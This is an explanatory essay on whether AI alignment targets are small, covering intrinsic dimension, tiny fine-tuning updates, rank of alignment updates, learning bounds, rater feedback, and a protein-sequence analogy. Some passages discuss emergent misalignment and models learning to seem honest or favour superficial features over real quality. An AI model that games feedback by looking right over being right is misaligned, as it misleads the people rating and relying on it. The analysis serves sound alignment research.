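Li and colleagues' 90% threshold is a tolerance of this kind. At that threshold, a network with 199,210 weights that reads handwritten digits has an intrinsic dimension of about 750. A differently designed network with 44,426 weights has one of 290 for the same task. When the researchers tried to match ordinary training completely, the measured dimension varied widely and could be nearly as high as the number of weights.

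For the small-target dispute, 90% is a lenient standard. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten would pass it.

### From 750 numbers to 13

Li and colleagues started from random weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to language models already trained on large amounts of text. The table shows the intrinsic dimension of two tasks for four such models. The tasks are judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and whether two questions mean the same thing.

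| Starting model | Paraphrased sentences | Equivalent questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The tasks are the same in every row, so these figures can't be counts of the rules for recognising a paraphrase. They also depend on how much pretraining a model has had. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a copy of RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks during pretraining. The intrinsic dimension kept falling as training continued, even though the training text did not include the data for those tasks. It also tended to be lower for larger models.

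Around the same time, engineers were looking for cheaper ways to fine-tune large models. A widely used method is the *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At the smallest setting, rank 1, A is a single column and B is a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. But a model contains many such matrices, so rank-1 adapters for Llama3-8B have about 3 million numbers in total.

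*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reduced this much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest directions from each of the model's weight matrices and recombines them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers that set how much of each random matrix to use, and many layers can share the same numbers.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, using GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote several solutions to each problem and received a reward for each correct final answer. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%.

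Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues found that this method needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

### Thirteen numbers and the rules of arithmetic

To solve a word problem, a model has to understand a short story, pick out the quantities, choose the right operations and carry them out. Qwen could already do this for three quarters of the problems before Morris and colleagues trained it, so their result doesn't show that arithmetic has 13 independent rules.

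The number of trained parameters needed also depends on factors unrelated to arithmetic, including the training method, as the supervised results show, and the model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or earlier training may explain this, and cite evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems before.

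How many parameters need training can depend on the starting model, even between two versions of Qwen. Across six maths benchmarks of varying difficulty, training 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 87% of the average improvement from full fine-tuning. Training 196 parameters gave a version specialised in mathematics only 29%, and training 100,352 gave it only 80%.

A task can have an intrinsic dimension of zero and still have rules, as arithmetic does. Morris and colleagues took their baselines for those six benchmarks from another team, which reported that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' definition requires only 90% of the fully fine-tuned score, which is 82.5%, so the model needs no adjustments.

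Morris and colleagues theorize that 13 numbers could be enough because the model may already have the knowledge it needs. Training would then only have to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

They also hypothesize that supervised training needs larger updates because the model learns irrelevant detail along with what matters. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit, so 7,500 problems, with four solutions to each and three passes through the data, provide at most 90,000 bits, all about whether a solution was correct. A written-out solution contains much more information, but most of it concerns wording, and nothing in imitation training marks which parts matter. If this is right, the size of an update partly reflects how much irrelevant detail the training data contain.

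As with arithmetic, a small update might greatly improve a model's behaviour because the model had already learned what people care about, however many things that includes. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and say that their findings may not extend to other fields.

### Does alignment training leave a low-rank mark?

An update's rank is different from the number of parameters trained to produce it. Training a single number that multiplies a fixed random matrix gives an update that uses every direction. A rank-1 update to a large matrix uses only one direction, but it takes thousands of numbers to specify. Some researchers have looked for low rank as a separate sign that alignment training makes a small, simple change.

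*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared the activations of the small model Llama-3.2-1B with those of its instruction-tuned version on 80 prompts, each with one answer people had preferred and one they had rejected. Chaudhury replaced the original model's activations with the tuned version's, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The middle layers had the largest effect. Keeping only the four strongest components of the tuned activations had almost exactly the same effect as using all of them.

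The forum post *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* cites this as evidence that a few dimensions capture most of what alignment training does. But Chaudhury gives the variance in those four components as about 15% in the text and 0.986 in a table. If the figure is 15%, a small part of the variance accounts for the effect, but if it is 98.6%, the components contain nearly all the variance and we would expect them to reproduce the effect. The components also describe how the tuned model's activations vary in general, not how they differ from the original model's.

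Other studies measure the rank of the weight update itself. Any update to a matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its *singular value*. One measure of rank is the number of directions whose singular value is at least 1% of the largest. Another is *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square.

The number of directions that pass the 1% threshold can be much larger than the stable rank. Suppose an update has one direction with strength 10 and 99 directions with strength 1. All 100 directions pass the threshold, but the stable rank is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2.

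*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares both measures with their values for random noise. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B as shares of the highest possible rank. For the preference runs, which started from a model Altaf had already fine-tuned on instructions, the table shows only the change from that point.

| Training data | Directions above the 1% threshold | Stable rank | Share of squared strength in the top direction |
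|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia articles | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Wikipedia with the words scrambled | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Human-style preferences | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| The same preferences, half of them swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| None (random noise) | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The update from fine-tuning on instructions looks almost like noise by the first measure, but its rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise by the second. Both results hold because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion weights.

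However, the pattern is not specific to alignment. Instruction data did not stand out from Wikipedia or code in this model, and in a second model its stable rank fell between theirs. Scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, gave the lowest stable rank in both models.

The swapped preferences are an even closer comparison. Altaf trained one copy on 10,000 pairs of answers and another on the same pairs after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first copy favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, close to chance. Yet the two updates had nearly the same shape, and their strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two separate runs on the real preferences. The test is limited because the copies shared half of their labels and the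 first learned the preferences only moderately well. Stronger preference training might produce a clearer difference between the updates.

An update can also have the same rank as a successful one and still ruin the model. Altaf took the singular values of the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into the released assistant, and combined them with random directions. Applying the resulting update to the base model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 59.5% to 5.8%, whereas the real update raises it to 64.5%. Stable rank and the other measures are identical for both updates because they depend only on the singular values.

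Low rank is therefore no evidence that an update has taught a model good values, or that there were few values to teach. Altaf notes that Chaudhury's result concerns activations, which an analysis of weights does not address. A similar comparison would be useful for activations, to check whether four components also reproduce the effect of fine-tuning on Wikipedia or swapped preferences.

### Bits given the model

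Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret intrinsic dimension as the length of a task's description, but this length applies only if one already has the model. With RoBERTa-Large, they can store the paraphrase task in less than a kilobyte. They add that a model must itself be quite complex to allow such short descriptions.

The distinction can be written as an inequality. Let L(x) be the number of bits needed to describe a behaviour x from nothing, and L(x given M) the number needed by someone who already has model M. Apart from a small overhead for the instructions that combine the two,

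L(x) ≤ L(M) + L(x given M).

In Morris and colleagues' experiment, the last term is at most 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Storing the original model's weights at two bytes each takes about 15 gigabytes, so describing the trained model's behaviour from scratch takes at most about 15 gigabytes plus 26 bytes. It could take far less, but the 26-byte figure doesn't show how much less.

A short update works by selecting something that the original model almost does already. A 208-bit update can select from at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model, a tiny share of the versions that 7.6 billion weights allow. Whether any of these 2²⁰⁸ versions has acceptable values depends on what the model learned before the update.

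The update also describes only what the trained model does. If a small update makes a model behave well on 90% of test questions, it describes a model that doesn't behave well on the other 10%. This doesn't show that human values themselves have a short description, even given the original model.

An equally small update can make a model behave badly. If adding a direction makes a model behave better, subtracting it may make the model behave worse, and specifying the sign takes only one bit. Emergent misalignment shows that training can accidentally select a broadly bad version of a model. A short description makes steering easier, but someone still has to know which version to select and be able to check the result.

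### Guarantees from short updates

Short updates do help alignment in one way, by making it harder for a model to look good in training by luck. At most 2^C different updates can be written in C bits. The chance that a particular bad update does well on m random examples falls exponentially as m grows, so if m is large enough compared with C, probably none of the bad updates will do well.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this reasoning into guarantees for a model with 4 billion weights. The main term in their formula says that accuracy on new problems is at most about

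√(C × ln 2 / (2m))

below accuracy on the training problems. Aghajanyan and colleagues had derived an earlier bound in which the gap grows with √(d/m), where d is the number of trained parameters.

To make C small, Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter with reinforcement learning, then used it as a teacher for a TinyLoRA adapter with 3,984 numbers. They rounded each number to one of five levels. The resulting updates ranged from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for writing database queries.

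For mathematics, C is 7,726 and m is 456,285, so the main term is 7.7 percentage points. Smaller terms, such as the error from testing on a sample of the problems, raise the total to about 11 points. Across the four subjects, the accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 6 to 11 points below the small adapter's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

The calculation doesn't count the bits in the original model, which is legitimate as long as that model doesn't depend on which training problems the researchers drew. Counting all 4 billion weights at 16 bits each would raise the main term for mathematics to about 220, or 22,000 percentage points, and make the guarantee worthless.

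Developers could in principle seek a similar guarantee for good behaviour, but they would need a reliable way to score it. A program can check answers to mathematics problems, and Zhu and colleagues could test code by running it. To score whether an action respects everything people care about, developers would already need to know much of what people care about.

The guarantee also applies only to new situations of the same kind as the training examples. To extend it to other kinds, Zhu and colleagues need scored examples from the new setting. The small-target argument concerns systems that gain far more power than they had in training, and scored examples from that setting might come too late. A guaranteed average of 99% would also still allow a disastrous choice in one case in a hundred.

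### Explaining an elephant to an alien

*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argues that evolution compressed human motivation into a few narrow channels, and that this makes human values learnable from a manageable number of examples. Commenters on the post also disagree mainly about the difference between describing something from nothing and describing it given a model.

One commenter offered emergent misalignment as further evidence. Because one or a few directions often control it, the commenter inferred that a very small part of activation space underlies a model's understanding of morality. They also suggested that the same structure might allow "emergent alignment", in which training a model to be good in many ways makes it good in others.

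Another commenter replied that this confuses the direction with the concept. The direction shows how the model rates whatever it is processing on a scale of goodness that it already has, but the scale may still be complex. The model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could use a single 16-bit number to explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them.

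The first commenter accepted that the direction doesn't contain the concept and placed it in the weights the direction activates, but argued that the concept can't be enormous. Some of these models have only 8 billion weights, which fit in 8 gigabytes at one byte each and also have to store everything else the model knows, so the commenter concluded that a decent approximation of goodness fits in 8 gigabytes. They wanted someone to measure what fraction of a model's weights deals with a given concept, since that would be the concept's real description length. A later reply agreed that each dimension could take a long time to describe, though not arbitrarily long.

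Another commenter in the discussion made the related point that a person's learned values may be complex even if the brain's built-in reward system is fairly simple, because those values also depend on a lifetime of complicated experience. A short reward function therefore doesn't limit the complexity of the resulting values, just as a short update doesn't limit the complexity of a fine-tuned model. The commenter thinks human values don't fill all the spare capacity of a brain, but doesn't think they are particularly simple.

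The elephant example shows that a concept isn't necessarily simple just because it corresponds to one direction. Morris and colleagues' result supports this, since a system that had never seen arithmetic could hardly learn it from 13 numbers.

The 8-gigabyte limit is correct but far too loose to help the critics. Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits. If a random goal has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of a hundred independent values right, getting them all right requires only 332 bits. Goodness could fit inside a small language model and still be an extremely small target for a process with no information about people. To make the target large, critics would need a limit hundreds of millions of times lower, and they would have to show that it covers what people value rather than a rough approximation of it.

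But developers start with a model trained on a great deal of human writing about goodness, so they don't have to explain it from scratch. Arbital's definition of the complexity of value applies to a system that has to act well without further looking at humans, and learning from human writing is a way of looking at them. The claim that value is complex could therefore be true and still have little bearing on how many bits developers must supply once a model has learned from that writing.

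Proponents of the small-target argument therefore need a reason to expect that selecting the model's concept of goodness will fail. They could argue that the concept is wrong in ways that matter only under strong optimisation, or that training changes what a model writes without changing its goals. Critics would have to show that a short update can select goals that remain acceptable in unfamiliar situations, not just improve answers on a test.

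Researchers could make progress on part of this by finding the shortest update that makes a model behave well in 90% of difficult cases, then 99% and 99.9%, including cases unlike those in training. If each stricter standard took only a few more bits, the critics' case would be much stronger. If the required length rose towards the size of the model, as Li and colleagues sometimes found when they tried to match ordinary training completely, the small updates that work at 90% would be weak evidence about a target with almost no tolerance for error.

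## How many examples it takes to find a small target

A target can be exponentially small and still take a modest number of examples to find. Suppose an acceptable goal has to set 100 independent values, each to within one part in 1,024 of its range. Under a uniform measure, the target's volume is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Drawing goals at random would have practically no chance of hitting it, but finding it by asking yes-or-no questions about the right goal would take only 1,000 questions.

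The first question might be whether the right weight on freedom is in the upper half of its range. Either answer rules out half of goal space. Ten such questions narrow freedom down to one part in 1,024, so doing the same for all 100 values takes 1,000 questions. In general, finding a region of volume 2⁻ᵇ takes b answers if each answer halves what is left, so the number of bits in the earlier tables is also the number of such answers needed.

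Correlation between values also reduces the number of questions needed. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) studies the game when some possibilities are more likely than others and the questioner knows the probabilities. The average number of questions can't be lower than the entropy of the distribution in bits. The questioner can find a list of r numbers by asking only whether a single number is below some level or equal to it, and this takes on average at most r questions more than the entropy. If correlations reduced the entropy of the 100 values from 1,000 bits to 400, such questions would find the goal in at most 500 steps on average.

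### What an answer rules out

These counts depend on getting the right kind of answer. Imagine a combination lock with 100 dials of 1,024 positions each. If the lock only opens or stays shut, each failed attempt rules out a single combination, and the search takes about 2⁹⁹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct position, 1,024 attempts are enough, because someone can turn all the dials together. (Natural selection also gets partial feedback, since it can keep changes that help only a little.)

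Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses a learner that always asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Any method needs at least log₂ N answers to pick out one of N hypotheses. Nowak proves that, under certain conditions, this learner needs at most a constant multiple of that number. The conditions hold, for example, when the learner is looking for a flat boundary that divides n-dimensional space in two. The number of answers then grows in proportion to n, and only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

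A theorem in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) is less encouraging. Two agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until they probably agree, within a tolerance, about the expected value of each of M objectives. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the number of messages they need, which includes a term proportional to M times the number of possible states of the world. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2³⁰⁰ states, and agreement could take far too long even with a single objective. Most work on learning from people avoids this problem by assuming that the value of a situation depends on a manageable list of features.

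### Noisy answers and comparisons

People sometimes give wrong answers. If each answer is independently wrong a quarter of the time, it carries at most 0.19 bits, so the 1,000-bit target takes at least 5,300 answers. If answers are wrong 40% of the time, the target takes at least 34,000. Errors add fewer questions when they are known to be rare. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the case where the questioner knows a limit on how many answers are false. For a target of this size, raising that limit by one adds only about ten questions.

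AI companies rarely ask people direct questions about the right goal. They ask which of two answers is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual statistical model, in which each answer has a reward r that is a weighted sum of its features, and

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A rater picks the better answer 88% of the time if the rewards differ by 2, but only 52.5% of the time if they differ by 0.1. In the second case, it takes more than 500 comparisons to get one bit of information.

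Fine distinctions are therefore expensive. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound for a reward with n known features. After m comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

√((n + ln(1/δ)) / m).

Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed, and halving the error quadruples it. With ideal answers, halving the tolerance would add only one question per value. If the constant is 1, learning a hundred features with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence takes about 10,000 comparisons. The constant can be much larger when rewards differ a lot, because a rater's choice between an excellent answer and a terrible one is nearly always predictable and gives the learner little information.

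A language model's features are its activations, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for Mistral 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. With 4,096 features, the same calculation gives about 410,000 comparisons, which is many, but far fewer than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

### Values that the data never test

The bound measures error only in directions where the compared answers differ. If both answers in every pair offer the same amount of novelty, raters will make the same choices whether the right weight on novelty is large, zero or negative, so more pairs of this kind will not help find that weight.

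Suppose the data test k of n values and determine them exactly. The other n − k keep whatever distribution the training method gives them. If each of these is right with probability p, independently, the chance that the whole goal is acceptable is pⁿ⁻ᵏ. With 100 values, 90 of them tested, and p = 0.5, that is 1 in 1,024, however many examples the developers collect. If each untested value has to be right to one part in 1,024 and training leaves it uniformly distributed, the chance falls to 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

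Thin coverage can be harmful even when it isn't zero. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four possible actions. A learner that estimates rewards with the standard method and picks the action with the highest estimate loses at least 0.1 in reward on average, for any number of comparisons above one. Some actions have so little data that the learner can overrate one of them and then choose it. A pessimistic learner, which marks down actions that the data cover poorly, does better as the data grow. Zhu and colleagues think this helps explain why developers get better results when they keep a model close to its original behaviour during training. Pessimism makes the learner less likely to choose an untested action, but that action's reward remains unknown.

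### Correlation and the starting model

When values are correlated, getting the tested ones right can make it much more likely that the untested ones are right too. In the one-factor model with a correlation of 1/2, where any score above zero is acceptable, the chance of getting all n values right is 1/(n + 1). The chance that all n are right, given that k already are, is therefore (k + 1)/(n + 1). If 90 of 100 values have been tested and are right, the chance that the other 10 are also right is about 90%, compared with 1 in 1,024 under independence. If only half have been tested and are right, the chance that the rest are right is about 50%.

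As before, correlation helps much less if a score can also be too high. Suppose each score has to be within 0.5 of zero. The chance that ten untested values are all right is about 1 in 15,000 if the scores are independent. With a correlation of 1/2, it is at most about 1 in 700, even if the common factor is known exactly from the tested values.

Whatever preferences the model had before the comparisons began also fill the gap. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma models favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual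 goals, such as "success". The original language models differed in the same way.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but it never closed. With another dataset, closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from both others after that many. The starting models' leanings largely persisted, presumably because the comparisons contained little about whether love matters more than freedom.

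This is not necessarily bad news, because people value both love and freedom, and a model that has learned from human writing may have reasonable preferences about many things that nobody tests. If it gets each of ten untested values right with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5, the chance of getting them all right rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 90%. The small-target argument requires this probability to be low for at least some of the values that matter most, while its critics need it to be close to 1 for all of them. These experiments measure one-word replies, so they do not settle what the probability would be for a powerful system's goals.

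### Feedback that rewards looking right

Feedback can also teach the learner the wrong version of a value. In most comparisons, the honest answer also looks honest, so the learner can't tell from the raters' choices whether they want honesty or the appearance of it. The two can be separated only when a false answer looks better. If the raters can't check the facts, they will tend to choose the false answer, and the learner will pick up the wrong value from the most informative examples.

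Existing systems already mistake superficial features for quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges. These models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Their choices conflicted with those of most human raters in 39.4% of evaluations, and in more than half of the evaluations that tested for vagueness or jargon. The paper looks for the source of these preferences in the training data, where a superficial feature can help predict which answer people chose.

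More data does not correct this kind of error. Nowak's noisy version of the search assumes that every answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If raters are right 60% of the time on some question, the majority of 101 independent answers is right 98% of the time. If they are right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 98% of the time. Following the majority would then lower the chance of getting a value right from 50% to 2%.

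### A calculation that ends in 20 billion demonstrations

*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* offers a calculation to show that learning would be hopeless if human values had many dimensions. It uses a theorem from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, about a machine that learns by watching an expert. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of n known features. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ as much as one now, so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of about ten steps and γ = 0.99 about a hundred. With m demonstrations, where

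m ≥ 2n / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2n/δ),

the machine's total reward will be within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ.

The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05 and compares 10 dimensions with 1,000. The table shows the results, along with those from a later bound in Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*.

| Features | Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.9 | Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.99 | Syed and Schapire, γ = 0.9 | Syed and Schapire, γ = 0.99 |
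|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million | 1.1 million | 108 million |
| 1,000 | 212 million | 21 billion | 1.9 million | 191 million |

Under the first bound, reducing the dimensions from 1,000 to 10 divides the number of demonstrations needed by 177, which the post rounds to about 200. It concludes that if complex values take at least 20 billion samples to learn, "we are doomed". The post expresses confidence in the direction of its argument but not in the numbers.

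The arithmetic is right, but the theorem doesn't support the words "at least". Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations are enough, but not that a learner needs that many. In their driving simulator, which had 15 features, their algorithm learned each of five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit other cars, from a single two-minute demonstration. With the post's settings and the shorter horizon, the formula gives 1.9 million demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng judged the driving by eye, so this is only a rough test of the bound.

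Most of the effect of the number of features, n, also comes from a loose step in the proof. Abbeel and Ng estimate the expert's average on each feature and require the combined error, measured as a straight-line distance in n dimensions, to be small. Each average must then be √n times as accurate, which takes n times as many demonstrations. But they assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so if every average is within ε of its true value, the weighted total is too, however many features there are. Syed and Schapire use this to get a bound that contains n only inside the logarithm, and they believe the improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's method as well. Going from 10 features to 1,000 then multiplies the number of demonstrations by only 1.8.

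The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε is an amount of total reward. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the total can reach 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, so an ε of 0.1 is a tolerance of 1% or 0.1%. With a true 10% tolerance, 1,000 features require 2.1 million demonstrations under the first bound and about 19,000 under the second, whatever the horizon.

Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound for comparisons that better supports the post's claim. In the worst case, the number of comparisons any method needs grows in proportion to the number of features, so 1,000 features need about 100 times as many comparisons as 10. Low dimension does make learning easier in that setting, but needing 100 times as many comparisons doesn't make learning impossible. The theorem also counts the features the learner has to weigh, which may be far more numerous than human values.

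None of these figures is the number of demonstrations needed to learn someone's values. Abbeel and Ng stress that their method may never recover the expert's reward function. It only has to match the expert's behaviour in the same environment. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on Arbital, treats what they call a reward function as a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the machine's attempts. A machine could match an expert perfectly in ordinary situations and still have a different goal, which would lead it to act differently in some other situations. The theorem also assumes that someone has already supplied the right list of features.

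### Looking for an elbow

The post proposes a way to measure how many dimensions human values have. Researchers would collect N pairwise comparisons on questions about values, use them to predict further answers, and see how the predictions improve as N grows. The improvement should level off once there are enough comparisons to identify all the dimensions. According to the post, this should happen at around 150 comparisons if there are about ten dimensions.

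In the standard bound, error is proportional to the square root of n/N, where n is the number of features and N is the number of comparisons. Error therefore falls gradually, without a sharp bend. With ten features and a constant of 1, it is 0.26 after 150 comparisons and 0.13 after 600. Where the curve seems to flatten depends on the scale of the graph and on how noisy the answers are. If people give the same answer only 80% of the time when asked the same question twice, predictions will stop improving at some point, however many values those people have.

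A clear elbow could also reflect only the largest components. In the earlier example of 20 values, three large components hold 80% of the variance and 17 small ones hold the rest. Suppose a learner sees ratings of options that mix the components at random, and half the variance in the ratings is noise. After 50 ratings, it has removed over 90% of its initial uncertainty about the three large components, but only about a third of its uncertainty about the small ones. It can then predict about 80% of what is predictable, and the next 50 ratings add only about 7 percentage points. A researcher who saw the curve flatten might report three dimensions instead of 20.

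Further comparisons from the same source as the first ones leave the same values untested. A thousand questions about politics and work wouldn't show whether a model treats agony as bad. Stable rankings can also be misleading. The rankings of Christian and colleagues' reward models settled well before training ended, but models trained on identical data still differed on love and freedom.

A more informative test would look for gaps in the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of answers that differ in the direction the existing data cover least. Researchers could combine this with Christian and colleagues' method by training learners from several different starting models on the same comparisons, then testing them on subjects left out of the training data. If the learners disagreed, the data would not have fully determined what they learned. If they agreed with each other and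 with people, the missing values would probably be correlated with the tested ones or already present in the starting models, though learners with the same blind spot could agree with each other and still be wrong.

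## The same argument about proteins

Creationists used an argument of this form against evolution long before anyone applied it to AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Cells use 20 kinds, so there are 20ᴸ possible chains of length L, a set biologists call *sequence space*. For a length of 100, there are about 10¹³⁰. Tretyachenko, Vymětal and colleagues (2017), in *Random protein sequences can form defined secondary structures*, contrast this with an estimate that at most 10¹⁵ different proteins exist. Only a tiny share of the possible chains do anything useful, so creationists argue that chance could never have found one and that someone must have designed the proteins in living things.

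Biologists agree that useful chains are rare, but they deny that evolution finds them by picking at random. Some critics of the small-target argument say that AI developers don't pick goals at random either.

### Why estimates of rarity differ so much

*Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space* (Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of the useful share of protein sequences range from one in 10¹² to one in 10¹²⁶. Much of the difference comes from what researchers count as useful.

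Some researchers make a large collection of random chains and look for any that do a given job. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* (2007) describes how such experiments can start with as many as 10¹³ different chains and select the successful ones over several rounds. Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak (2001) looked for chains of 80 amino acids that bind ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. About one chain in 10¹¹ bound ATP, though some summaries put the figure at one in 10¹².

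Others test how much damage a natural protein can take. Douglas Axe (2004) studied a 153-amino-acid part of β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics such as penicillin. He estimated that as few as one chain in 10⁷⁷ would form a working version. Random sampling could not find anything that rare, so he extrapolated from chains that differed from the natural one at about 30 positions.

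| What counts as success | Length of chain | Share that succeed | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding into a compact shape | 50–80 | 5–20% | 2–4 |
| Binding ATP | 80 | 1 in 10¹¹ | 37 |
| Working as part of β-lactamase | 153 | 1 in 10⁷⁷ | 256 |
| Folding into the structure of OmpA, a bacterial membrane protein | 171 | 1 in 10¹²⁶ | 419 |

The first row gives earlier estimates that Tretyachenko and colleagues cite, and the last comes from a computer model by Tian and Best (2017). The ATP experiment accepted any chain that did the simple job of binding ATP, however it did so, while Axe's estimate covers only chains that do a harder job in the same way as one natural enzyme. Axe's requirement is also stricter per position in the chain, at 1.7 bits compared with 0.46 for binding ATP.

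### Miller's formula

*A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* (Miller, 2025) offers a general way to make such estimates. Miller works at the Biologic Institute, a research group that has received funding from the Discovery Institute, the best-known organisation promoting intelligent design. Isakova and colleagues took their range of estimates from an earlier paper by Miller.

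Miller starts from experiments that make n random changes to an enzyme and record the share P(n) that still work. For several proteins, the results fit

P(n) = e^(−αn − βn²),

where α reflects the damage that each change does alone and β reflects how much worse the damage gets as changes accumulate. For β-lactamase, α is 0.104 and β is 0.019. The curve implies that 88% of enzymes with one change still work, 5% with ten changes, and 0.6% with 14, the largest number in the data.

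After enough changes, an enzyme has no stability to spare, and Miller assumes that each further change then has at most a fixed chance t of being harmless. The share of all chains of length L that work is then at most tᴸ. This is the pⁿ formula from the small-target argument, with positions in a chain instead of values. With t = 1/3 and the 263 positions of β-lactamase, the share is at most one in 10¹²⁵.

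Raising a number to the power 263 greatly magnifies any error in it. Miller's main calculation for β-lactamase gives one in 10¹⁴⁶ if t is 1/3 but one in 10¹¹⁹ if t is 1/2. A different method, which estimates t from how much mutations weaken the folded protein, gives one in 10⁸⁷ with a lenient cutoff. The estimates for this enzyme differ by a factor of up to 10⁵⁹.

The main calculation also assumes that practically no working chain differs from the natural enzyme at more than 57% of its positions, although the data stop at 14 changes. It would therefore exclude an unrelated protein that did the same job. Miller replies that living things often have no more than about ten independent solutions to the same problem, so including unrelated proteins would make little difference. But this figure covers only the solutions evolution has found, and there may be many more.

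### Keeping partial successes

Even if useful proteins are as rare as Miller thinks, we can't tell from their rarity how long evolution takes to find one. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) analyses a well-known example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, which resembles the earlier combination lock. Here the lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each and opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. At one random guess per second, opening it takes about 10²⁵ years on average. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes when the wheels must be solved in a fixed order, and less than two minutes when they can be solved in any order.

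With b letters per wheel and L wheels, random guessing takes bᴸ tries on average. Solving the wheels in order takes about b × L tries, and solving them in any order takes about b × (ln L + 0.58).

This example assumes that each correct letter helps regardless of the others. In real proteins, the effect of one amino acid often depends on the rest, which biologists call *epistasis*. In 1970, the biologist John Maynard Smith illustrated evolution under this restriction with a word game in which the player turns WORD into GENE by changing one letter at a time, and every step has to be an English word. One solution is WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. As Isakova and colleagues point out, changing the second letter from O to E works in GONE but not in WORD.

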